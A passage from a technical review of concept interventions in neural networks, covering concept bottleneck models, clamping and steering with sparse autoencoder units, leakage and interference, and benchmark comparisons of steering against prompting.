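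A drop in accuracy also combines two effects that matter separately to a person making corrections. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports them as "error correction", the share of wrong answers that become right, and "collateral damage", the share of right answers that become wrong. One of its interventions keeps the concepts that the labels mark as present in an image and sets all the others to zero. In one test, this corrected 27% of the wrong answers but made 44% of the right ones wrong, and accuracy fell from 81.7% to 50.7%. In another test, it corrected 12% of the wrong answers and made 35% of the right ones wrong. The model was very sensitive to the intervention, but a user would have been better off leaving the concepts unchanged.

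To find out whether people can correct LCBM, researchers would have to take photographs that it misclassifies, show people the units and their names without revealing the right class, and let them change the values. The researchers would then count how many errors people fix, and how many right answers people change to wrong ones when they do the same with other photographs. De Santis and colleagues report neither count.

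## Why does the output not follow the concept's name?

Even when a person knows what a unit means and which value it should have, setting the unit to that value may change the output in a way the unit's name doesn't imply, or hardly change it at all. The intervention then meets the conditions of meaning and value but fails on response. SAEs are a good place to look for the cause because an intervention on an SAE has a few separate steps, and each can go wrong.

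### How to clamp a unit

Clamping means holding a unit at a chosen value while the model runs. With an SAE, it takes five steps:

1. **Encode.** The encoder turns the activations x into a code z.
2. **Clamp.** The person replaces the value of unit j, zⱼ, with a chosen value v.
3. **Decode.** The decoder turns the altered code back into activations.
4. **Restore the error.** The person adds back the reconstruction error, x − x̂.
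5. **Run the later layers.** The model computes its output from the result.

Only unit j has changed, so the first four steps amount to adding a multiple of its decoder direction, **d**ⱼ:

x′ = x + (v − zⱼ)**d**ⱼ

In the three-unit SAE from the chapter on encoders, a word with activations (1.3, 1.6) had one active unit, with a value of 2.06 and the direction (0.6, 0.8). Doubling the unit's value moves the activations to about (2.54, 3.25). Clamping it to zero leaves only the reconstruction error, (0.06, −0.05).

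Gu, Beattie and colleagues (*From Activation to Intervention*, 2026) use the same formula on image models, but multiply the unit's current value by a factor instead of choosing a new value. A factor of 1 leaves the activations unchanged, so any change in the output must come from the chosen unit and not from the SAE's errors.

Clamping a unit to v changes its activation by v − zⱼ, so it can weaken the concept wherever the unit was already more active than v. If someone clamps a "formal tone" unit to 2 throughout a text, a word where the unit was at 0.5 becomes more formal, but a word where it was at 3 becomes less formal. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, therefore adds the same amount of the decoder direction in every context instead of clamping units.

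### Detecting a concept and producing it

The vector that best detects a concept is usually different from the vector that adds it. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained this difference for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013). Confusing the two vectors in that setting could lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place.

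In the simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal mixed with the patient's heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best detector has the weights (1, −1). The two weights are equal in size, even though the second sensor records none of the signal. When the signal increases by 1, the recordings change by (1, 0).

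Now suppose these are two activations in a neural network, and someone tries to strengthen the signal by adding the detector's weights to them. The first activation rises by 1 and the second falls by 1. The only combination of signal and heartbeat that produces this change is 2 more of the signal and 1 less of the heartbeat. The intervention therefore changes the concept by twice the intended amount and also changes the heartbeat, which is unrelated.

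Haufe and colleagues give another example in which the two conditions differ only in the first channel, yet the best classifier has weights in the proportion (1, 2). The second channel gets the larger weight because it helps cancel noise that the two channels share. To get from a detector to the vector that produces the concept, they use the covariance between the activations x and the signal s:

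producing vector = cov(x, s) / var(s)

If the signal and the heartbeat are independent, this gives (1, 0) in the first example, as it should.

The same problem affects supervised concepts. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) studied concept activation vectors, which are directions for labelled concepts, usually taken from the weights of a linear classifier. They created image pairs that differed only in one concept, such as a timestamp pasted onto a photograph of a skin lesion, so that the difference in activations gave the true direction. They then compared the classifier's weights with the producing vector, which for a yes-or-no concept is the difference between the average activations with and without it. On all three datasets and in every convolutional layer, the producing vector was closer to the true direction, while the classifier's weights were better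 at telling the images apart.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) point out in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* that the covariance formula assumes the concept varies independently of all the others, which is often untrue. If most red shoulder patches appear among reeds, the difference between the averages also includes reeds. Their method learns a detecting and a producing vector for each concept without labels. It computes the producing vector only from image patches that contain the concept, assuming that the other concepts vary independently within that group.

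Clamping an SAE unit adds its decoder direction, not its detector. But people usually name the unit after the inputs that activate it, and those depend on the encoder. Gu and colleagues show two units that are active on nearly identical images, in the same regions. When the researchers changed each unit and turned the altered activations back into a picture, one unit controlled whether a pattern was present and the other controlled its density.

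In one test, a language model predicted which of two new images would activate a unit more, after seeing the images that activate the unit most. Adding pictures of the intervention's effects raised its accuracy only slightly on a set of North American bird photographs, from 66.3% to 68.2%, where guessing would give 50%. On ImageNet, with the same image model, the extra pictures lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 71.4%. The test measures how well the pictures help predict when a unit is active, so it would miss any effect of the intervention that has little to do with that.

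Conversely, a unit's decoder direction can match a concept perfectly even if the encoder never activates the unit when the concept is present (*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, 2026). Adding the direction would then produce the concept, but clamping the unit to zero would do nothing, because its value is already zero.

Being able to read a concept from a model is also weak evidence of how much the model relies on it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares the effect that a probe implies for a unit with the measured effect of deleting that unit. Even when both effects were in the same direction, the implied effect was a median of 7.5 to 11 times the measured one.

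### Overlapping units keep the concept alive

If the decoder directions of two active units overlap, deleting one unit leaves part of its concept behind in the other.

Suppose unit 1 has the direction (1, 0), unit 2 has the direction (0.8, 0.6), and both are active with a value of 1. The activations are then (1, 0) + (0.8, 0.6) = (1.8, 0.6). To remove the first concept, someone clamps unit 1 to zero. The table shows how far the activations lie along each unit's direction before and after clamping. The last row shows what it would take to remove the first concept completely.

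| Values of units 1 and 2 | Activations | Along unit 1's direction | Along unit 2's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | (1.8, 0.6) | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0 and 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| −0.8 and 1 | (0, 0.6) | 0 | 0.36 |

Deleting unit 1 lowers the reading along its direction from 1.8 to only 0.8, because unit 2 supplies the remainder. It also lowers the reading for unit 2 from 1.8 to 1.0, although unit 2 itself is unchanged. Removing the first concept completely would require setting unit 1 to −0.8, which the encoder of an ordinary SAE never produces, and would also remove most of the second concept.

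How much this matters depends on how the later layers read the activations. A layer that reads along (1, 0) still reads 0.8 of the first concept after the deletion. A layer could instead use weights of about (1, −1.33), which cancel unit 2's contribution as the brain detector cancels the heartbeat. Its reading would be 1 before the deletion and 0 afterwards, so the deletion would work perfectly. We can't tell from the SAE's dictionary which of these the model does.

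The absorption example from the previous chapter is an extreme case of overlap. The unit for "short" carries some of the "starts with S" direction, so the model can still spell "short" after the "starts with S" unit is deleted.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measured how much units overlap in practice. They argue that the angle between two directions isn't enough, because it makes no difference to the reconstruction if the units are never active together. They define the interference between units i and j as a product of three numbers:

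interference = overlap × co-activation × magnitude

The overlap is the dot product of the two decoder directions. The co-activation is the share of inputs on which both units are active, and the magnitude is the average product of their values on those inputs. Two pairs of units can therefore have the same interference even if one pair interacts weakly on many inputs and the other strongly on a few. Someone who tests an edit on a small sample could easily miss the rare, strong interactions.

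Interference appears in the squared length of the reconstructed activations, which Costa and Tolooshams call energy. In the two-unit example, the energy is 1.8² + 0.6² = 3.6. Each unit alone would contribute 1, and the remaining 1.6, or 44%, comes from their overlap.

The researchers trained four types of SAE on activations from Pythia-160M, each with 16,384 units and about 40 active at a time. In SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights, the usual design, the overlap terms amounted to roughly 40–50% of the energy. Positive and negative terms partly cancelled, leaving 15–25%. This total comes from hundreds of pairs on each input, so a typical pair overlaps far less than the one in the example.

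During training, the average overlap across all pairs of directions rose, while the interference fell from an early peak. The SAEs had separated the directions of units that were often active together and left other pairs overlapping. This is sensible for reconstruction but less helpful for steering, which can switch on a unit in a context where it would normally be off. The unit may then be active alongside units that it rarely accompanied in the training data, and their directions may overlap.

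Costa and Tolooshams didn't measure how interference affects the output, and they caution that a large overlap term isn't necessarily harmful. Their results make incomplete deletion plausible in ordinary SAEs, but they don't show how often it happens.

Labelled concepts can also overlap if researchers represent them as directions in an ordinary network. A basic CBM avoids this overlap by giving each concept its own entry in a list, so setting the entry for red shoulder patch to zero leaves none of that concept in the entry for black body. The concept can still remain elsewhere if information about it leaks.

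### Information that bypasses the concept

An intervention changes one unit, but the model may have the same information elsewhere, such as in the reconstruction error. In the chapter on encoders, the activations had a component of 2.06 along unit 3's direction, but the tiny SAE with ReLU and lowered biases gave the unit a value of only 0.46. The other 1.60 ended up in the error. Clamping unit 3 to zero removes the 0.46, but adding the error back restores the 1.60, so more than three quarters of the concept remains.

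Leaving out the error would remove this remnant, but also everything else the SAE missed. That could do more damage than removing the concept, since even GPT-4 got much worse at predicting text when it ran on reconstructions alone. The person must therefore either delete the concept incompletely or change far more than that concept. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes the same difficulty for researchers who use SAEs to trace a model's computations. Their explanation of the model can reproduce its output while depending on error terms that nobody has interpreted.

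Information can also bypass an edit through other parts of the network. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. If an SAE covers only one layer's output, an intervention doesn't remove what earlier layers have already added to the total. An SAE trained on the residual stream covers the whole total, but an intervention changes it only at the edited tokens, and later layers can still copy information from the others. For example, if someone deletes a "French" unit on the last word of a prompt, the model can recover the language from the words before it.

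*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* contains some evidence that tokens other than the last one affect the output. Its probe read only the last token, and it often wrongly implied that deleting a unit would have no effect. In almost all of these cases, the unit was never active on the last token, so it must have influenced the output from an earlier one.

Removing the dimension that holds a concept may still leave traces of the concept in the network. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes how to cut all the connections into and out of that dimension. The paper predicts, but does not measure, that the concept will have left a detectable imprint on the other dimensions.

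### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A CBM's concept values can leak information beyond the concepts they are named for, even though the bottleneck should prevent information from bypassing the concepts. The concept loss requires each value to predict its concept, but, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* points out, it doesn't require the value to exclude other information.

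Suppose a CBM gives the red shoulder patch a value of 0.85 when the bird is in a tree and 0.95 when it is among reeds. Both values mean "present", so the concept loss is low either way. If reeds help to identify the species, minimizing the task loss trains the classifier to use the difference. When a birdwatcher corrects the value to 1, the classifier then also treats it as evidence of reeds, even if there are none.

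A vector has far more room than a single number for information about other concepts. Some supervised models, called concept embedding models, give each concept a vector, as LCBM does with its 128-number embeddings. LCBM computes every embedding from the same activations of the whole photograph, and its loss doesn't prevent the embedding for "eyes/beak" from describing the wings. If someone switches "wings" off, the classifier could still get information about the wings from another unit.

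*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* tests for leakage by trying to predict a property that isn't among the model's concepts. One predictor uses only the true concept labels, and the other also uses the model's internal concept values. If the second does better, the values must contain information beyond the concepts. The table shows how much of the uncertainty about the property those values removed.

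| Dataset and hidden property | Ordinary network | CBM | Concept embedding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm images: horizontal position | 35% | 28% | 43% |
| Coloured shapes: floor and wall colour | 46% | 18% | 16% |
| Coloured shapes: orientation | 43% | 21% | 41% |
| CUB birds: unused attributes | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The shapes' orientation is irrelevant to the models' task, but the CBM still retained some information about it, and the concept embedding model retained about as much as a network with no concepts. Leakage on the bird data looks small, perhaps because the labelled attributes already determine most of the unused ones, so the concept values can add little information about them.

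Leakage can make correct interventions harmful because replacing a predicted value with the true one erases information that the classifier relied on. This happened with the robot classifier labelled by CLIP. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* also reports that correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error of ordinary CBMs. On a set of animal photographs where every model leaked little, the different kinds of CBM responded to corrections almost identically. Training methods can reduce leakage, but this usually lowers accuracy somewhat when the concepts don't fully determine the answer.

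### Values the later layers never met in training

The later layers learned to process the activations that the model produces without intervention. A clamp can create activations unlike any of those, and training did not determine how the layers should respond to them.

This problem arises even when a person corrects a labelled concept to "present". Many CBMs pass the classifier a raw score for each concept, and the function that converts this score to a probability reaches 1 only when the score is infinite. Koh and colleagues therefore set the score to its 95th percentile in the training data to mark a concept as present, and to its 5th percentile to mark it as absent. This keeps the score within its usual range, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that the percentile has no basis in probability theory and may be far from the concept's typical score.

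SAEs have no agreed limit of this kind. In their image edits, Gu and colleagues sometimes push a unit's contribution below zero. This lets them exaggerate the absence of a concept, but the encoder cannot produce such values.

Clamping one concept to a large value can suppress unrelated concepts, even when their directions are at right angles. Many language models rescale their activations to a standard length before passing them to a layer. Suppose a sentence has activations (2, 1), where the first number represents its topic and the second its formality. Clamping formality to 20, a value chosen to make the effect obvious, gives (2, 20), and rescaling this to the original length gives about (0.22, 2.22). Formality has only roughly doubled, while the topic has lost almost nine tenths of its strength. This could explain why a model with a strongly clamped unit might write formal sentences without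 a clear topic.

Keeping every value within its usual range doesn't fully solve the problem, because the combination may be new. "Red shoulder patch" and "webbed feet" can each have an ordinary value in a photograph even if they never occurred together in training. In some of their edits, Doumanoglou and colleagues reduce this risk by moving the activations only along combinations of the concept directions they have learned, in order to stay within the region where the network represents concepts. This restriction prevents arbitrary movements but still allows unfamiliar combinations of concepts.

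Duan's results for GPT-2 are slight evidence that the strength of an intervention affects its side effects. He used statistics of the units to choose a group that should cause few side effects. When he added 0.5 or 1 times each unit's decoder direction, the chosen units disturbed other units less than a comparison group did, relative to the size of their effect. When he added twice the direction, this advantage shrank. A unit that has few side effects at low strength may therefore have more at higher strength.

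### The same push has different effects in different contexts

In the blackbird example, the classifier added up weighted concepts, so raising the red shoulder patch by 0.9 always added 3.6 to the score for the red-winged blackbird. In the later layers of a deep network, the same change to a concept can have different effects in different texts. Suppose a layer computes max(0, concept + context − 2), where "context" is a number that depends on the rest of the text. If the context is 0, raising the concept from 0 to 1.5 leaves the result at 0. If the context is 2, the same change raises the result from 0 to 1.5.

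Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much a unit's effect varies across contexts. They used Gemma 2 2B and three SAEs with about 65,000 units each: a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE, and a "Matryoshka" SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size. They deleted the same unit in up to 64 contexts and recorded how each deletion changed the model's logits, its scores for every possible next token. If a unit works like a control for one concept, these changes should all point in roughly the same direction.

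The researchers expected the answer to depend on the unit's role, so they selected two groups, which they call value-like and pointer-like units. Value-like units hold a piece of information, such as the country a city is in. Pointer-like units take part in an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as finding an earlier sequence of words and copying the word that followed it.

| Units | Number tested | One steady direction | A small set of directions |
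|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |

Of the 10,632 value-like units included, 25 had one steady direction. Another 14 had effects along a single line, but in opposite directions in different contexts. Most of the rest had effects too scattered to summarise with a few directions, or fitted none of the patterns the researchers tested for. Thousands more value-like units were left out because they had too few measurable effects.

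Despite this inconsistency, the units affected the model's answers. Hoang and colleagues deleted nine pointer-like TopK units together on a task where the model has to match words in the prompt to a label. Accuracy on questions the model had previously answered correctly fell from 100% to 18.4%. When they instead deleted nine other units with similar activity, accuracy averaged 93.6%.

We should expect the effects of pointer-like units to change with the prompt. A unit that helps the model copy a word should favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Its name may describe this role accurately, and the output may follow the name, even though no fixed set of words becomes more likely. The results for value-like units are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to edit a model. Hoang and colleagues suggest that deleting a "France" unit might make "Japan" more likely in one sentence and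 "Spanish" in another, depending on the grammar. Someone who knows the unit's name can predict that France will become less prominent, but not what will replace it.

The study covers one layer of one small model, and the researchers describe their cut-offs for a "steady" direction as conventions. They also measured only deletions, so turning a unit up might have more consistent effects.

Context affects supervised concepts as well. Researchers often make a steering direction from pairs of texts that do and don't show a behaviour, and Duan notes that these directions can fail to work across prompts. Labels help determine what a direction means, but later layers still process it together with everything else in the prompt. CBMs mostly avoid this problem if their classifier is a fixed weighted sum.

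### Predicting side effects before steering

If some units have steadier effects than others, it would help to know which ones before steering with them. Duan tested whether easily computed statistics of a unit could predict how steady its effects are. He selected 300 units in each of four language models and added each unit's decoder direction to the last token of Wikipedia texts, some of which strongly activated the unit and others of which didn't activate it at all.

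He measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is the average cosine similarity between the logit change in each context and the unit's average logit change, so it is 1 if the effect always points the same way. Collateral spread is the number of SAE units in a later layer whose values change by more than a small threshold.

There is a simple reason to expect a link between geometry and spread. For a small push of size α along a decoder direction **d**, the change in a later unit is approximately

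α × (**g** · **d**)

where **g** is the direction in which that later unit is most sensitive. A decoder direction that overlaps with many of these sensitive directions will disturb many units. Duan therefore included a statistic called decoder crowding, which measures how close a unit's decoder direction is to its nearest neighbours in the dictionary. Another statistic, the direct-logit footprint, measures how much the direction would change the logits if it went straight to the output without passing through the layers in between.

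For each model, the table shows the strongest single predictor of a side effect that Duan highlights. It then shows how well a combination of statistics, excluding activation strength, predicted each measure for units left out of the fitting. All the figures are rank correlations, where 1 is a perfect prediction of the order and 0 is no better than chance.

| Model | Strongest single predictor | Combined: stability | Combined: spread |
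|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Crowding, for spread (0.47) | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | Direct-logit footprint, for spread (0.39) | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Length of the encoder weights, for stability (0.35) | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Direct-logit footprint, for spread (0.46) | 0.45 | 0.63 |

In all four models, the combined statistics beat predictions based only on how often or how strongly a unit activates. But no single statistic was best in every model, so someone using a new model would have to measure the side effects of a sample of units and refit the predictor. The figures for spread also need some caution because they are raw counts, and a unit with a large effect will tend to disturb more units whatever its geometry.

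Duan's more practical test avoids much of this problem by dividing the spread by the size of the effect. He used the statistics to pick some units that should steer cleanly and some that should not, then compared the two groups on new texts. The table shows the results for his main selection method in each model, with the units expected to steer cleanly listed first.

| Model | Stability: clean; messy | Spread per unit of effect: clean; messy |
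|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61; 0.54 | 3.49; 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88; 0.80 | 0.68; 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.17; 0.21 (not significant) | 0.43; 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22; 0.21 (not significant) | 0.21; 0.28 |

In Llama, selection reduced the relative spread by about a quarter, which could be worthwhile for someone choosing among thousands of units. In Gemma the reduction was only about 4%. Selection didn't significantly improve stability in either of these larger models. Even the units that Duan's method picked as clean had a stability score of only about 0.2, on a lenient measure that treats opposite directions as the same. When he repeated the Llama experiment with an SAE four times as wide, the statistics still predicted side effects, but selecting units by them helped less reliably and improved stability instead of spread.

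## How well do interventions work when they are measured?

Duan's scores measure how steadily a unit changes a model's next token, but people who steer a model usually want to change whole answers. To test for that, researchers let the steered model finish its answers, grade them, and compare the grades with those for a simpler method or a random change. They have done this for social bias, writing about a given topic, and medical triage. The results range from better than a written instruction to no better than chance.

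### Steering social bias in Claude

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic amplified a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began talking about the bridge. *Evaluating feature steering* (Anthropic, 2024) then measured the effects of steering the same model. From an SAE with millions of units, the researchers picked 29 that seemed to represent social biases or political views. They added each unit's decoder direction at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and had the steered model answer multiple-choice questions. Two tests covered general and medical knowledge, and the others covered social bias and opinions on abortion and immigration.

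At steering strengths between −5 and 5, accuracy on the knowledge tests stayed fairly close to normal for all 29 units. Outside that range it fell sharply, and strong steering sometimes made the model unusable. The researchers therefore looked for changes in bias and opinion only between −5 and 5, which they call the "sweet spot".

| Unit | What the test measured | Change as strength rises from −5 to 5 |
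|---|---|---|
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-abortion answers | +50% |
| Left-wing political ideologies | Anti-abortion answers | −47% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | Anti-immigration answers | +21.6% |
| A unit for immigration | Anti-immigration answers | +3.9% |
| Gender bias awareness | Gender bias | +10% |
| Gender bias awareness | Age bias | +13% |

The units affect answers about abortion as their names imply. But the pro-life unit changed answers about immigration over five times as much as the immigration unit did, even though it doesn't seem to be active on texts about immigration. The "gender bias awareness" unit is active on discussions of gender bias, so someone might turn it up to make the model more careful, but this would make the model's answers more biased. The name describes the topic of the texts that activate the unit, but not whether turning the unit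 up increases or reduces bias.

The most useful unit was "Multiple perspectives and balance". Raising its strength from 0 to 5 lowered age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without making the model less accurate on the bias test.

The study didn't test unrelated units for comparison, so we can't tell how much of each change any disturbance of that size would have caused. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) made this comparison in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They steered Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, to refuse harmful requests. The model also refused more safe requests and did worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning. Steering an unrelated unit lowered its test scores by a similar amount, so much of the damage seems to come from the disturbance and not from the concept of refusal.

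A better bias score can also be misleading. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes worked as intended in models that had only been pretrained. In fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotypes, which an overall score would not reveal.

### AxBench: steering compared with asking

Anthropic's researchers compared steering to prompting only briefly, and found that the two had similar side effects. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on a much larger scale, using the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with SAEs at two layers of each model. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE units and tested how well various methods could detect each concept in a text and steer the model towards it.

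In the steering test, the model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. Wu and colleagues drew ten instructions per concept and tried 14 strengths. They used five of the instructions to pick the best strength and the other five for the final score. A second language model graded each answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it included the concept, whether it was relevant to the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

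score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

The score is 0 if any grade is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen later used the same test. In one example, they steered Gemma with an "alcohol" unit and asked it how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir", then added a warning to drink responsibly. The answer got 2 for concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, for a score of 1.5. When they steered it with a "China" unit and asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, it wrote a guide to Beijing. This got 2 for concept but 0 for relevance, so its score was 0.

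The table shows the averages over both models. Detection is the probability that a method gives a higher value to a text with the concept than to one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. The maximum steering score is 2.

| Method | Labelled examples? | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Yes | not tested | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | Yes | 0.94 | 0.54 |
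| Difference between averages | Yes | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| SAE unit, chosen by description | No | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE unit, chosen by detection | Yes | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Probe | Yes | 0.94 | 0.10 |

Prompting puts an instruction to include the concept, written by a language model, before the task. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights on sample answers that contain the concept. ReFT-r1, the paper's own method, trains one direction both to detect the concept and to produce it.

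Prompting beat the SAE on about 95% of concepts, counting ties as half a win. Some methods that use labels and need much less compute also beat the SAE. One of them, the difference between averages, only subtracts the average activations for 72 texts without the concept from the average for 72 texts with it.

Methods that detected a concept well did not always steer well. The probe and the difference between averages were equally good detectors, but the difference between averages steered more than twice as well. We would expect this from Haufe and colleagues' distinction between vectors that detect a concept and vectors that produce it. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the SAE unit that best detected each concept, detection rose from 0.70 to 0.92 but steering got slightly worse.

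The SAEs had some disadvantages in this comparison. If Neuronpedia's description of a unit is wrong, the unit can steer perfectly towards the concept it really represents and still score 0. Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions explain part of the result. Developers also train chat models to follow written instructions, which favours prompting, although that unfairness matters little to someone who only wants the model to write about a topic such as baseball.

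### Choosing units by their effect

If activity on a concept doesn't show that a unit can produce it, we can turn the unit up and look at the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned this into a quick test called the output score:

1. Apply the model's output weights directly to the unit's decoder direction. This gives the 20 tokens that the direction would favour if it skipped the remaining layers.
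2. Give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and turn the unit up strongly.
3. Among the 20 tokens, find the one that the model now ranks highest as its next token. Call its rank r and its probability p.
4. Compute (1 − r/V) × p, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and subtract the same quantity for the model without steering.

A unit whose top tokens were forms of "hair" had an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at moderate strength made Gemma continue "She saw a" with a girl whose hair was a mess. A unit for "primary" had an output score close to zero, though it was reliably active on the word. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

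Arad and colleagues also gave each unit an input score, the share of its most activating tokens that are among the 20 tokens its direction most promotes. Few units had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores tended to be high in early layers, and output scores in later layers. So most units that steer well promote different tokens from the ones that activate them.

They then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, leaving out units with low output scores. The other methods' results come from Wu and colleagues.

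| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as Wu and colleagues measured it | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE, all units, as Arad and colleagues measured it | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE, units with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| LoRA | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, measured against Wu and colleagues' results. In their own tests, filtering multiplied the unfiltered score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. The rest of the improvement comes from differences in how the two teams ran the test. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable grader may be responsible.

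The way Arad and colleagues averaged the grades probably contributed too. Wu and colleagues combined the three grades for each answer, then averaged over answers. Arad and colleagues averaged each grade over the answers first, then combined the averages. Suppose one answer gets 2, 2 and 0, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. Wu and colleagues would score both answers 0, for an average of 0. Arad and colleagues would average the grades to 1, 2 and 1, for a score of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the score, so the comparison with LoRA and prompting is too favourable to SAEs.

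Filtering also removes concepts from the evaluation. Even a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of randomly chosen units in an earlier experiment. The filtered SAE scores cover only concepts whose units passed, whereas the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all 500. Filtering is fine for someone who wants to know which units are worth using, and checking a unit takes only about six seconds, but it doesn't help someone whose concept has no unit that passes.

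### Naming units after Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen kept the SAE but replaced the descriptions. They used posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where people tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each unit, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the unit was active, and predicted that a tag applied if that share was above a threshold. They tried 19 thresholds and kept the best.

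They scored how well units matched tags with a version of F1 calculated as if every tag applied to one post in a thousand. This makes scores comparable between rare and common tags, and heavily penalises units that are active on posts without the tag. They then dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and units with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best unit-tag pairs for each forum.

The test of these pairs on Gemma 2 9B used answers to 20 instructions, generated at 20 steering strengths. The strength for each unit was chosen on some instructions and scored on others. For several forums, steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench. It remained below prompting, though it nearly matched prompting on the grade for including the concept. Prompting also did better with the new tags than with Neuronpedia's descriptions, probably because the tags are simpler.

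Jørgensen and Hansen present separate strengths for each unit as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues also chose a strength for each concept. The improvement must therefore come mainly from the choice of units and their names. Other results in the paper support this. When they steered with 100 random units under their Neuronpedia names, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. The units they had selected did better than random ones even with the Neuronpedia names. Leaving out the output score made little difference, so most of the benefit came from matching units to tags.

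This success depends on labels, because identifying reliable units required thousands of posts that people had tagged. It also depends on being free to choose the concepts, since the method keeps only the tags that some unit matches well. The result therefore shows that certain units can be used for steering, but not that a person can find a unit for any given tag.

The comparison with LoRA is approximate because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, not the Stack Exchange tags. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their settings on one layer and seven forums, then tested them on another layer and the remaining four forums, so the settings are less likely to suit only the layer and forums used for tuning. But they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different set of SAEs.

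The grader may have missed some successes. When steered with a "Spain" unit, the model wrote a comment in Spanish in some code. With a "cavalry" unit, it turned "The chicken is ready to eat" into a sentence about a hungry horse. Both outputs got 0 for including the concept. Still, Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend steering for everyday use. They call it "an exercise in controlled damage" and see its value mainly in research, where it can test whether a unit's name is right.

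### Steering with many units at once

A concept may be spread over several units, so steering with a group of them might work better than steering with one. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several ways of ranking units and found that adding more of the top-ranked units did not steadily improve steering with any of the rankings. Beyond a certain number, units with little effect or the wrong effect outweighed the useful ones.

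Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chooses units as a group instead. The task is to ask a question that deepens a discussion. There are seven types of question, such as questions about causes or about alternatives. For each type, Morise collected at least 10,000 examples written by a language model and recorded how often each unit was active on them. The method then looks for a combination of units that would bring the model's activity closer to the examples. For a unit that is active with probability p in the steered model and q in the examples, it measures the difference as

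H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This difference is zero when p and q are equal and largest when one is 0 and the other is 1. The algorithm sums these differences over all units. At each step it chooses the unit that most reduces the total, given the units it has already chosen.

The table shows results for 100 units at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each figure is the share of 200 questions that a grading model assigned to the intended type.

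| Type of question | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 80% | 98% |
| Causes | 100% | 94% |
| Scope | 93% | 26% |
| Consequences | 96% | 100% |
| Implementation | 100% | 75% |
| Evidence | 100% | 91% |
| Alternatives | 94% | 91% |

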